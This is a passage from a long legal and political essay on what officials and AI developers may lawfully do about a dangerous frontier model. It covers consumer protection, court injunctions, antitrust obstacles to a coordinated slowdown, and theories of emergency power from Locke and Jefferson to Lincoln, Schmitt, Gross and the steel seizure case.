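Consumer protection law is a better fit for a dangerous model on general sale. The FTC can act before any injury occurs if a practice is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. It can also ask a federal court for an injunction while its case continues. Khan, its former chair, argues that existing laws already cover "dangerous, unvetted or defective products", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. But this law protects customers, and about 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an internal research model that nobody had bought. The FTC would therefore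 have had trouble identifying consumers whom OpenAI had treated unfairly.

State attorneys general can also go to court. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, a lawful way to seek what an impatient official might try to impose by decree. A judge generally asks whether the state is likely to win its underlying case, whether irreparable harm would follow without an injunction, and whether the injunction would do more harm than good. The state therefore needs a law that OpenAI has broken or is about to break, and a judge with no technical training has to assess predictions about an unfinished model. A Florida court may also hesitate to supervise work in California, and its order would not bind OpenAI's rivals. But the company gets a hearing, the public can read the order, and a higher court can correct it.

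Courts are sometimes fast enough for this. Judge Lin suspended the government's actions against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued, and a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours if the evidence is strong.

Congress can also act quickly. It passed the PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Leicht cites that law as a warning, because legislators acting in a scramble gave the executive more power. The essay therefore favours passing a minimal AI statute soon, even if its quality suffers somewhat. A useful statute could be very short. It might let a named official suspend a model for 30 days on written evidence, subject to court review, and leave the harder questions about testing and liability for later.

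For officials, these routes weaken the second premise considerably. Their powers are weakest when a company uses a dangerous model only internally, because it may not have exported or sold anything. Officials may then have to rely on the company's cooperation or a judge's willingness to apply general law to a new danger. In other cases they have several possible powers, each with gaps. On 3 August five senators asked the administration which legal authorities it intended to use against risky models and how a company could challenge a decision. Until officials can answer those questions, they are in a poor position to say that they have tried everything the law allows.

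### What can a developer lawfully do?

A developer worried about its own model can stop working on it. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January 2027. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and it will wait longer if that work is not good enough by January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that make its models more capable, and was moving more than a hundred others.

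A developer can also lawfully restrict access to a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or let outsiders see what goes on inside the company. In September, though no law required it, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators from an outside organisation, such as the testing group METR, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished models.

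Developers can also ask for rules that bind them. Amodei's November essay proposed compulsory risk assessments before a company trains a frontier model, uses it internally or releases it. Officials could follow clear procedures to block any of these steps if the risk was unacceptable. The essay also proposed that a company wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Anthropic is already testing a 14-day delay. The difference gives some idea of how much more caution a company will accept when its rivals must accept it too.

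Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. His complaint is fair about how far anyone can rely on Anthropic's promises. But Anthropic needed nobody's permission for any of these steps, which undermines any claim by a developer that it had no lawful way to be careful.

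When the danger comes from a rival's model, a company can warn the public, report what it knows to the authorities and help likely victims repair their software, but it cannot make the rival stop. Slowing down alone may not help either, since a rival may take the lead. In their July statement, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta blamed "intense competitive pressure" for the difficulty of slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The obvious solution is for rivals to slow down together, but the law may obstruct this.

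### Can rivals agree to slow down?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against collusion, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A company that stops training on its own has made no agreement. If four companies promise one another to stop, they have arguably agreed to limit what they produce. Courts usually treat such agreements between competitors as illegal per se, meaning that the courts do not ask whether there was a good reason. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) concluded that a company's lawyers may have good reason to advise against a joint pause.

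More useful agreements carry more legal risk. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities and notifies the others, which then stop work on similar models until someone has found and fixed the problem. If companies can ignore the notice, the antitrust risk is small, but none of them can count on the others to stop. If they sign a contract with inspections and penalties, they can trust one another more, but a plaintiff can use the contract to prove the agreement. Felstead thinks a middle version, in which each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, would be easier to defend. Under that version, one company's failed test would still halt another company's work.

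A court might instead apply the more lenient "rule of reason" and weigh the agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Even then, safety is hard to use as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good for the public. AI developers could reply that their products endanger people who never bought them. That might persuade a judge, but the developers would be taking a large risk because a successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses.

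On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for frontier companies to coordinate a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they agreed with him the same day. Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a class action alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of a subscription.

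Public replies to an essay are fairly weak evidence of a conspiracy, but the suit shows that even talk of a joint slowdown can get a company sued. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), however, the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

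AI companies did take the request to Congress and federal regulators. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as one for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which goes much further than Amodei's waiver for conversations. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, made the "moat-digging" remark. He suspected the companies of using regulation and an exemption together to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

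Several antitrust lawyers think the companies don't need an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety and offered a meeting to any frontier company with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division before, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Miller also sees more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

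Much of this disagreement is about what "cooperation" includes. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical details of cyber threats. Mondaq warns that the same reasoning may not cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases, which worry Felstead. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, defends such agreements. He argues that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe eventually increases output, and that the law protects it as a restriction that serves a legitimate joint purpose. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down. In his view, if they had agreed on safety procedures, any delay in releases would merely have been a consequence. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports both views.

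Bergmayer's advice seems sensible, though a judge could decide that a safety procedure was a pretext if its only effect was delay. The companies could also describe a plan to the Justice Department through its business-review process, and the department would state whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. A favourable answer would not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. The states have opposed exceptions for particular industries, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*.

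Exemptions call for caution because competitors can also agree to be less safe. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they had worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to go beyond the legal minimum. AI companies with a broad exemption could do something similar, such as agreeing that none will offer better safeguards than the rest.

Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If Congress required every developer to stop at a defined level of danger, the companies would be obeying the law instead of making a deal. The U.S. Senate's July bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), includes an antitrust exemption, but its definitions concern things like stolen weights and tampering, so it seems aimed more at security threats than at the pace of development.

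Antitrust law therefore leaves developers with choices, though perhaps not the most effective ones. They can slow down separately, exchange technical warnings and lobby together for a law that binds them all. But uncertainty about the law can discourage even the safer forms of cooperation. Just Security reports that the law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly about security problems. That uncertainty is a strong reason for clearer guidance, but it restricts developers much less than a legal ban on caution would.

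### Would breaking the law work better than waiting?

The third premise is easy to overlook because people tend to assume that a drastic act will succeed. Commerce could take Fable offline, but that could not remove the same abilities from other companies' models. A developer that broke into a rival's servers might delete one copy of a model and miss the backups. The more companies there are near the frontier, the less any one company, or an order against it, can achieve. Customers may also move to a model that is harder to control. The senators who wrote in August worried that unpredictable restrictions would push American allies and businesses towards Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

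Those open models provide the best argument for the fourth premise. Just Security notes that once a company has published a model's weights, no one can ever withdraw the model. A statute passed the following month can punish the company but cannot recover the copies. On this view, a country cannot treat AI as it might treat a new kind of vehicle, permitting it, seeing what goes wrong and then writing the traffic rules, because by then there may be nothing left for the law to decide.

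This is a strong argument for legislating early, and for acting quickly against an irreversible release. It is much weaker for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch that model off next week as easily as today. Emergency measures can also be hard to reverse. Leicht observes that officials often pull back from their interventions in AI but usually leave part of them in place. The letter in which Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable reserved Commerce's right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, and Spencer Fane found no defined criteria in it for doing so. If officials act now and expect Congress to correct their measures later, Congress may never do so.

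Acting also has victims, as the shutdown of Fable showed, and anyone weighing action against delay has to consider what those victims lose.

### Can officials plead an emergency that they helped to create?

The gap in American law is partly a political choice. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on reporting large training runs, and Commerce dropped the planned listing of model weights. In its July 2025 plan, the administration promised to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", and in a later policy framework it tried to dissuade Congress from overseeing frontier development. Trump's June order ruled out the kind of licensing that Lutnick soon imposed on Anthropic. In September Trump again rejected calls for regulation. Congress also let several bills stall, and in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a way to shut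 their models down.

Officials who turned down the ordinary powers can hardly complain about lacking them. Similarly, international law generally bars a state from pleading necessity for breaking its obligations if it contributed to the emergency.

The objection has limits, though, because the people in danger may have had no part in the choice. If a model is about to disable a hospital, the patients deserve protection whether or not the president once opposed an AI bill. Some officials may also have argued for the missing statute and lost, or taken office after the decision. So the government's role in creating an emergency shouldn't automatically bar officials from acting. But it does make their claims of surprise less credible and strengthen their duty to ask Congress for proper authority at once. Both effects are stronger the second time. Lutnick might have said in June that nobody had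 foreseen the problem, but Commerce could not say so about another letter in 2027.

Developers face a version of the same objection, because they build the systems whose dangers they describe. A company that has lobbied against safety laws can't easily argue that the lack of them left it no choice. A company that has asked for binding rules has a better case, though it still chose to train the model.

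### No lawful option, or no convenient one?

A lawful option is unavailable if it would come too late or could not affect the danger. It is only inconvenient if it would probably work but is expensive or embarrassing, or requires showing the evidence to a judge who might say no. On 12 June, officials could have put their evidence to Anthropic in writing, asked for a suspension of a few days, written a narrower order about the staff who handle the weights, or gone to court. Anthropic or a judge might have refused. But Anthropic could switch off its Fable model at any time, and even a source on the government's side thought a short pause would have been enough.

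Larkfield, the invented company with a model that can attack power grids, could present a much harder case. Suppose it announces on Friday night that it will publish the model's weights at noon on Saturday. An official calls the company without success, then asks a judge for an emergency order. The judge believes the evidence but finds no law that allows the court to stop the publication. Disconnecting one server before noon would prevent it, but after that it will be too late. All four premises may now be true, and the official faces a real choice between obeying the law and preventing the harm.

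None of the disputes of 2026 came close to that. Even Larkfield's case changes completely if the judge refuses because the evidence is poor, since the official then had a lawful option and used it, and the court found that the danger had not been shown.

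## When may an official act outside the law?

Suppose that the official in the Larkfield case disconnects the company's server at 11.40 on Saturday morning, twenty minutes before the weights are due to go out, even though the judge has explained that no law allows it. Writers on emergency power disagree about what should happen afterwards. Some regard the act as a proper part of an executive's job, and others as an offence that the public may choose to forgive. Critics of both views think they give the next official too much freedom to act outside the law.

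### Locke and the burning house

The English philosopher John Locke made the classic case that acting outside the law can be part of an official's job. Chapter 14 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (about 1690) describes prerogative, the executive's power to act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it". In his example, the law protects an innocent man's house, but someone may have to pull it down to stop a fire next door from spreading.

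Locke thought rulers needed the power to act outside the law because lawmakers cannot foresee every accident, and because a legislature is too large and slow to deal with one quickly. Both reasons apply to frontier AI, but they justify acting where the law is silent better than they justify acting against it. Where the law gives no direction, the executive can fill the gap without breaking any rule until the legislature "can conveniently be assembled". Acting against a law needs a stronger reason. Locke argued that government and its laws exist to preserve the members of a society, so laws should sometimes give way when strict obedience would destroy what they protect.

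Locke was less helpful on who decides whether a ruler has used this power well. He expected people to tell easily from the results. If such a ruler clashed with the legislature or the people, he saw "no judge on earth" between them, and the people could only "appeal to heaven", which in practice meant revolt. The law professor Oren Gross called that remedy "a tall order" in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). But Locke was describing a king who decided when Parliament met. Congress meets without the president's permission, and American courts hear cases against officials. Both can judge a modern American official, who cannot cite Locke as a reason to avoid them.

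Two other passages count against a generous reading of the chapter. Locke wrote that when people limit prerogative by statute, they take nothing that ever belonged to the ruler, so he offers little support to an official who skips a procedure that Congress wrote for emergencies. He also repeated a saying that the reigns of good princes have always been the most dangerous to liberty, because worse rulers later treat their predecessors' good deeds as precedents.

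American lawyers have often read Locke's idea into the presidency. Steilen (2018), in *How to Think Constitutionally About Prerogative*, studied more than 700 American texts from 1764 to 1788 and found that their writers almost never used the word "prerogative" in Locke's sense. Americans drafting their first constitutions distinguished royal prerogatives from executive power, which they understood as a narrower power to carry out the law. Gross, however, holds that many founders accepted Locke's theory. Both can be right if the founders believed, as Thomas Jefferson did, that an officer might have to break the law in a crisis, but did not believe the Constitution authorized it.

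### Jefferson and the officer's own risk

John B. Colvin asked Jefferson whether high officers sometimes have a duty to go beyond the law. Jefferson, who had left the presidency the year before, replied in *Thomas Jefferson to John B. Colvin* (1810) that obeying the written law is a high duty but not the highest. He argued that a country that perished by keeping strictly to its laws would lose the laws as well, "absurdly sacrificing the end to the means".

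His first examples concern survival. At the battle of Germantown, General Washington turned his cannon on a citizen's house because the enemy was using it against his army. If a ship runs out of food and meets another that has plenty but refuses to share, the hungry crew may take supplies by force.

Jefferson then imagined that in the autumn of 1805 the president could have bought the Floridas for a reasonable price. Congress had not voted the money but was due to meet in three weeks. If the offer would last that long, the president had powerful reasons to wait. But if the president knew that a hostile congressman, John Randolph, would drag out the debate until spring, by which time the seller would have changed its mind, Jefferson thought the president ought to buy the territory and trust Congress to forgive him for breaking the law.

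Jefferson's ship example is a better guide than his Florida example. The ship's crew would starve without the food, but the United States would have survived without Florida. Jeremy Bailey makes a similar point in his introduction to the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to John B. Colvin*, observing that the Florida example no longer seems to be about self-preservation. That example also treats a congressman's lawful opposition as an obstacle to get around. A president who thought Congress was too slow on AI could use it to justify almost any order, whereas the ship example would cover only a disaster that was close and otherwise unavoidable.

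Jefferson held that an officer who acts outside the law must judge the case "at his own peril" and then accept the judgement of the country. He did not claim that this makes the act lawful. He excluded people with "petty duties", and cases where the stakes are small and there is time to use the law. He also wanted the public to judge officers by what they knew when they acted. General James Wilkinson had arrested suspected conspirators in New Orleans and sent them to Washington, though the law entitled them to a trial where they were. Wilkinson expected a British fleet that never came, but Jefferson excused him because he could act only on the information he had.

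Jefferson's rule is fair, but Wilkinson's case does little to support it. Historians later established that he was in the pay of Spain and had been close to the leader of the conspiracy. An officer's own account of what he feared is weak evidence, so anyone who applies the rule needs records from the time and witnesses who did not share the officer's interests.

In a naval case from the same period, an officer took the risk and Congress later repaid him. Congress had authorised the navy to seize ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's order also covered ships sailing from them, and Captain George Little followed it when he captured a Danish-flagged vessel leaving a French port. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held that the president's order could not make the seizure lawful, and Little had to pay damages. Congress repaid him in 1807. As Gross points out, the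 repayment vindicated Little without making the seizure legal. Andrew Jackson waited 29 years for Congress to return the $1,000 that a judge fined him in 1815 for defying a court in New Orleans.

### What Lincoln did in 1861

Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter on 12 April 1861, while Congress was out of session. President Abraham Lincoln called for 75,000 volunteers and led the war effort for nearly three months without congressional approval, according to an introduction to Lincoln's *Message to Congress in Special Session* (1861). He blockaded Southern ports, enlarged the army and spent money that Congress had not authorised. He also let his generals suspend habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a judge examine whether the detention is lawful.

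After the suspension, soldiers arrested John Merryman, a suspected Southern sympathiser, in Maryland on 25 May. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the general responsible to bring him to court, but the general refused, citing Lincoln's authority, according to Teaching American History's *Ex parte Merryman*. Taney then ruled that only Congress could suspend the right.

When Congress met on 4 July, Lincoln defended his measures in different ways. He told its members that the military steps, "whether strictly legal or not", had answered a public necessity, and that he trusted Congress to ratify them. On habeas corpus, he asked whether "all the laws but one" were "to go unexecuted", and the government to collapse, to avoid violating that one. He then immediately denied that he had violated any law, though people often quote the question as an admission that he broke the law for a good cause. The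 Constitution allows suspension during a rebellion and does not name the branch that may order it. Lincoln argued that the framers could not have wanted the danger to run its course until Congress assembled, especially when rebels might prevent it from assembling.

Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus was therefore an exercise of disputed authority. His enlargement of the army came closer to openly breaking the law, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies, and Lincoln partly conceded this. In an 1864 letter, he made a third argument, that otherwise unconstitutional measures might become lawful if they were indispensable to preserving the nation. This argument is the most dangerous of the three, because an official who believes it has no violation to admit and no reason to ask for approval.

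Congress used a law on soldiers' pay to approve much of what Lincoln had done. Section 3 of U.S. Congress' *An Act to increase the Pay of the Privates* (1861) "legalized and made valid" his orders on the army, navy, militia and volunteers, as if Congress had authorised them beforehand. The section does not mention habeas corpus. A note in the margin cites five proclamations, the last of which suspended habeas corpus on Key West and other islands off Florida, according to the *List of the Proclamations in this Volume*. But the note is weak evidence that Congress had approved the arrests in Maryland. Congress dealt with those more directly in 1863, when it authorised the president to suspend habeas corpus during the rebellion. The same law made a presidential order a defence in court for anyone sued or prosecuted over a past arrest (*Series III Volume III* of the Union's war records).

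Lincoln's conduct is the best American example of ratification after the fact, in which a legislature or the public approves an act that was unlawful or unauthorised when the official did it. He acted in public, reported to Congress and asked for its judgement. But Congress had little real freedom to refuse. The war was under way, many Southern members had left, and a vote against section 3 was also a vote against the soldiers' pay. Lincoln had also chosen the date of the session and could have called Congress back sooner.

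### Schmitt's exception

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, thought it was a mistake to look for legal conditions. His book *Political Theology* (1922) opens with the claim that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, meaning the suspension of the normal legal order. He argued that legal rules assume a normal situation, and that nobody can list in advance every way it might break down. He concluded that no rule can settle when an emergency exists or what an official may do about it, so somebody has to decide, and the person whose decision holds is the real ruler.

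The dispute between Lincoln and Taney illustrates part of Schmitt's point. The Constitution described the emergency but left open who could declare it, and for two years the general's troops settled the matter. But Congress then passed a law on the question, which counts against Schmitt. A legal system can name the person who decides, require reasons and set an end date, even if it can't predict the emergency.

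Schmitt's claim also doesn't establish whether the Larkfield official's act was justified, because it is about who holds power. It would be equally true of an official who disconnected the server to do a rival company a favour.

### Gross's procedure for breaking the law

Gross's article, published after the attacks of 11 September 2001, begins by criticising two familiar approaches to emergencies. In the first, a government insists that the ordinary rules apply unchanged, which he thinks no government in serious danger has ever really done. In the second, it accommodates the emergency by passing special laws and reading old ones broadly. He considers the second approach the greater threat, because the new laws and readings remain after the danger has passed.

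His alternative, the "extra-legal measures" model, keeps the law as it is but accepts that officials may sometimes break it openly. In the Larkfield case, the official would disconnect the server, announce the same day that no law allowed it, and give the reasons. Larkfield could sue and prosecutors could bring charges. Congress would then examine the evidence and might pass an act of indemnity, which protects the official from liability, or pay the damages itself. If Congress did nothing, the official would bear the consequences. Prosecutors can also decline to bring a case, a jury can refuse to convict, and a president can grant a pardon.

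Gross separates two questions that Locke treated as one. The first is what to do, and the second is whether any available choice is free of serious wrongdoing. Disconnecting the server may be the right choice and still involve serious wrongdoing. Larkfield may deserve compensation even if Congress applauds the official. Nobody can know beforehand whether the public will approve, and Gross expects this uncertainty to discourage rash action.

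Ratification can't make the act right at 11.40 on Saturday, because it hasn't happened yet. The moral condition has to concern something the official controls, which is whether other people will be able to judge the act. The official can keep the server intact, save the messages and test results, and leave Larkfield free to sue. An official who wipes the server fails the condition even if the danger was real.

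This matters more for AI than it did for Lincoln. Everyone in 1861 could see that there was a war, but if the official succeeds here, nothing happens on Saturday afternoon, and a prevented disaster looks the same as a false alarm. Outside testers could still run the captured model to find out whether it could attack a power grid, but not if the government classified the results, as it has classified the benchmark used to decide which models the June executive order covers.

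### Does an open breach do less damage than a stretched law?

Gross defends his model mainly with an argument about precedent, taken from Justice Robert Jackson's dissent in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), in which the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Jackson feared the ruling more than the military order. The order would probably end with the war, but a judicial opinion approving it would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for any later official with a plausible claim of urgent need. A court that stretched the meaning of "export" to cover every reply from a chatbot would set a similar precedent, whereas an official who disconnected a server and admitted breaking the law would leave export law unchanged.

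The Canadian legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus rejects the bargain. He argues that a government can't keep the rule of law by stepping outside it in serious cases, because it then enters a "legal black hole" where officials answer to no law. He thinks judges, legislators and administrators should instead work together to keep emergency action under legal control. The law professor Bruce Ackerman would do this partly by writing short-lived emergency powers into law beforehand. But Dyzenhaus and Gross largely agree that weak legal controls are dangerous because they can make arbitrary power look lawful. For this reason, Dyzenhaus thinks "grey holes", where officials follow a few legal forms that hardly restrain them, may be worse than black ones.

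In *The problematic but seductive call of prerogative power*, Verbois (2024) disputes the argument about precedent, contending that prerogative can create more dangerous precedents than legal uses of presidential power. There is good reason to think so, because when a president relies on a statute, later lawyers can argue about its words and conditions. If a president breaks the law and the public approves, the only lesson may be that presidents can break the law when they think they must.

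Lincoln's reputation supports Verbois's view. In May 1861 a general refused to produce one prisoner for one judge. In 2023, The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* cited the episode to argue that a president could ignore a Supreme Court ruling against controls on AI companies. The article quoted Lincoln asking whether he would break his oath by letting the government fall when disregarding a single law might save it, but left out his denial that he had broken any law. Gross hoped that an open breach would remain an exception "for this time and this time only", but people remember the act better than the conditions attached to it.

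The public may also be too forgiving. Gross admits that his model sets no limit on what voters can ratify, and replies that no constitution can save a people who have stopped caring about liberty. That is probably true, but it leaves a minority unprotected when the majority is willing to give up that minority's rights.

The threat of punishment is also weaker than the model requires. Gross notes that when a court orders a federal official to compensate someone for violating the Constitution, the government almost always pays. Since he wrote, the Supreme Court has held in *Trump v. United States* (2024) that former presidents can't be prosecuted for exercising their core constitutional powers and have at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. A president can also pardon subordinates for federal crimes. Impeachment and elections remain, but neither works well against a Commerce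 Secretary whom the president supports.

Gross's argument also depends on emergencies ending, so that people can judge them calmly afterwards. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, doubts that AI emergencies will end, because attackers using AI could keep the threat permanently high and each crisis would leave behind surveillance and screening systems for the next. The United States already has more than 40 national emergencies in force. Singh (2026), in *When the Exception is No Longer Exceptional*, a Princeton senior thesis, sees the country moving from Locke's pattern towards Schmitt's, with presidents bypassing Congress and courts deferring to them.

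On balance, Gross has the better argument about single, physical acts like disconnecting the server, because a judge who invented a power to cover such an act would change the law for every later case, while an official's honest admission of breaking the law would not. Verbois and Dyzenhaus have the better argument about repeated action. If officials take models offline three times a year and ask for forgiveness each time, they have an unwritten licensing system, and Congress ought to replace it with a written one.

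### The steel seizure and dangerous AI

The leading American case on unauthorised emergency action is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Harry Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again later, but Congress did nothing. Less than two months after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to order it, and he gave the mills back.

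Justice Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide to such cases. Under it, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act and lowest when the act goes against Congress's will. When Congress has been silent, whether the president has the power is uncertain and may depend on events. Jackson put the steel seizure at the lowest level because Congress had already passed laws on how the government could take property, and Truman had not followed them. In a passage that Steilen quotes, Jackson denied that military command included a "military prerogative, without support of law", to seize property because the armed forces needed it.

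An article in The New Republic argued that this ruling would not protect AI companies. It proposed that the president declare an emergency and put government-paid directors on the companies' boards. The directors would have no vote but could read every internal document on AI development. The article reasoned that the steel companies had only been making steel, whereas an AI company might be building a threat to the existence of the state. The plan would also leave the companies in private hands and be closer to gathering intelligence than to taking property.

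The first distinction is weaker than it looks. Truman also claimed that the nation's safety was at stake, and the Court ruled against him based on who had the authority to order the seizure, not on how important steel was. A greater danger may give Congress a better reason to grant a power, but it does not show that Congress has granted one. The point about ownership doesn't help much either, because Truman let the owners keep their property and told the managers to keep running the mills. Directors who only read documents would intrude less than Sawyer did, but the article also proposed giving them some say in AI projects.

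Two better arguments distinguish the steel case. First, Congress considered and rejected a government power to seize plants in labour disputes in 1947, but it has never voted to deny the president a power to halt a dangerous AI model. An order to halt one might therefore fall into Jackson's uncertain middle category. Second, presidents have more room to repel an attack than to prepare for one. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Court upheld Lincoln's blockade because a war had already begun. If an AI system were shutting down hospitals, a president who cut its connection to the internet would be in a legal position closer to Lincoln's than to Truman's. Neither argument would support halting a model that had only scored badly on a test.

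The article's fallback position was that a president could defy the Court in a true emergency. That goes beyond Gross's model, in which an official who breaks the law then submits to judgement. A president who also ignores the judgement leaves the public with only impeachment, the next election or Locke's "appeal to heaven".

### Which theory fits the June order?

Gross's model does not fit the order that took Fable offline. Lutnick claimed the authority of a statute, so he admitted no breach and had nothing to ask Congress to forgive. His letter gave no reasons, and David Sacks's post the next day does not make up for the lack of evidence that Congress or a court could test. No judge ruled on the order, and Congress never voted on it.

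Lutnick also had a practical reason to claim legal authority, because he needed Anthropic to switch off its own model. Captain Little could seize a ship with his own crew, and the Larkfield official can pull out a cable. If Lutnick had conceded in his letter that no law supported it, Anthropic could have ignored it without penalty, and he would have needed federal agents at a data centre to get the same result. Gross's model suits acts that officials can carry out themselves but works badly for orders that others must obey, and most government action on AI is likely to consist of such orders.

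*The Captured Exception* (2026), an essay on the order, draws on Schmitt. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. The essay argues that the two actions are consistent, because a government that refuses to bind itself by a general rule stays free to decide each company's case individually. This reading explains why one company received a letter while competitors with comparable models did not, and it fits the doubts about the government's motives.

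But the administration cited legal provisions for its order, which Schmitt's sovereign would not need to do, and it never claimed that the law had stopped applying. Its lawyers would have had to defend its use of those provisions in the customer's lawsuit, and it withdrew the order after 18 days. The essayist also overstates the conflict between the two documents, because an order that creates no licensing scheme of its own does not repeal the export laws.

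Locke's argument fits a little better. Commerce could argue, much as he did, that legislatures are too slow, and officials did believe they faced an emergency. But Congress had already written review and notice requirements into the law on emerging technologies. If Commerce skipped those steps, it was acting against the kind of limit Locke thought people were entitled to set, and its power would have been close to the lowest level in Jackson's scheme.

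Jefferson's rule about hindsight partly helps the officials. Anthropic's later finding that eight other models could reproduce the demonstration is weak evidence of what they could have known on 12 June. It matters much more for the next two and a half weeks, when they had time to check. Jefferson also excluded cases with "time allowed for a legal course", which counts against the officials because a short voluntary suspension would have given them that time.

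Lutnick accommodated an emergency by reading an existing statute broadly, which most closely matches the approach that Gross wrote his article to criticise. Dyzenhaus's term "grey hole" describes the result fairly well, because the letter had the form of law but gave no reasons, and the 2018 Act exempts such decisions from most ordinary judicial review. No court approved the reading, so the order did not set the kind of legal precedent that Jackson feared. It still set a practical precedent, because developers now know that they can receive such a letter on a Friday evening.

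Lincoln's treatment of the army suggests what Commerce could have done instead. An official can claim that a statute probably covers the case, concede that the claim is open to doubt, and ask Congress the same day to confirm or cancel the order. The company would still have a legal reason to obey, and Congress would have the facts while it could still change the outcome. Congress might not answer, as Truman found, and an official should not count its silence as approval. But Truman at least asked, while Lutnick imposed, relaxed and withdrew the order without asking Congress to approve any of those steps.

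## Can a private developer claim the same justification?

Suppose the person who disconnects Larkfield's server at 11.40 on Saturday morning works for a rival developer, Merrow, rather than the government. Merrow's directors have seen the same evidence as the official, and they know that the judge found no law allowing a court to step in. The danger and the result are the same. But Merrow's act is harder to justify, because much of what might excuse the official comes with public office.

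### What a company lacks

Voters elect a president, the president appoints officials, and Congress can question them, cut their budgets or impeach them. Nobody outside Merrow chose its directors. Their legal duties are mainly to the company and its shareholders, and a hospital harmed by their decision could not vote them out. Locke reserved prerogative for rulers, and Jefferson was writing about high officers when he defended breaking the law in a crisis.

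Merrow could admit what it did, as Gross would want an official to do, and Congress could then pass an act of indemnity. But the public would have less control over what happened next than it would with an official. Merrow could be prosecuted or made to pay damages, but a very rich company may treat a fine as a business cost, and it can lobby the legislators who are supposed to judge it. Merrow also profits when a rival loses a product, so outsiders would have good reason to doubt its account of the danger, even if the account were true.

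Some developers have adopted a legal form meant to widen their responsibilities. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. This gives them more freedom to put safety ahead of earnings, but it doesn't give the public a say, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue directors who neglect that purpose.

Companies have some legitimate authority because they own their models, usually understand them better than any official does, and have customers who agreed to their terms. That supports a developer's decisions about its own products, but it does little to justify decisions about anyone else's, since even an expert needs the consent of the people affected.

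### Withholding, refusing and imposing

A developer therefore needs little justification for withholding its own product, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. It needs more for refusing a lawful order, and the most for imposing something on people who never agreed to it.

Refusing an order is different because the law has told the company what to do. Suppose Hegseth had carried out his threat to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, the courts had upheld his order, and the company had still refused. The American philosopher John Rawls, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, calls this kind of act conscientious refusal, which means disobeying a more or less direct legal order when the authorities will know about it. His examples include a pacifist who won't serve in the army and a soldier who rejects an order that plainly violates the moral law of war.

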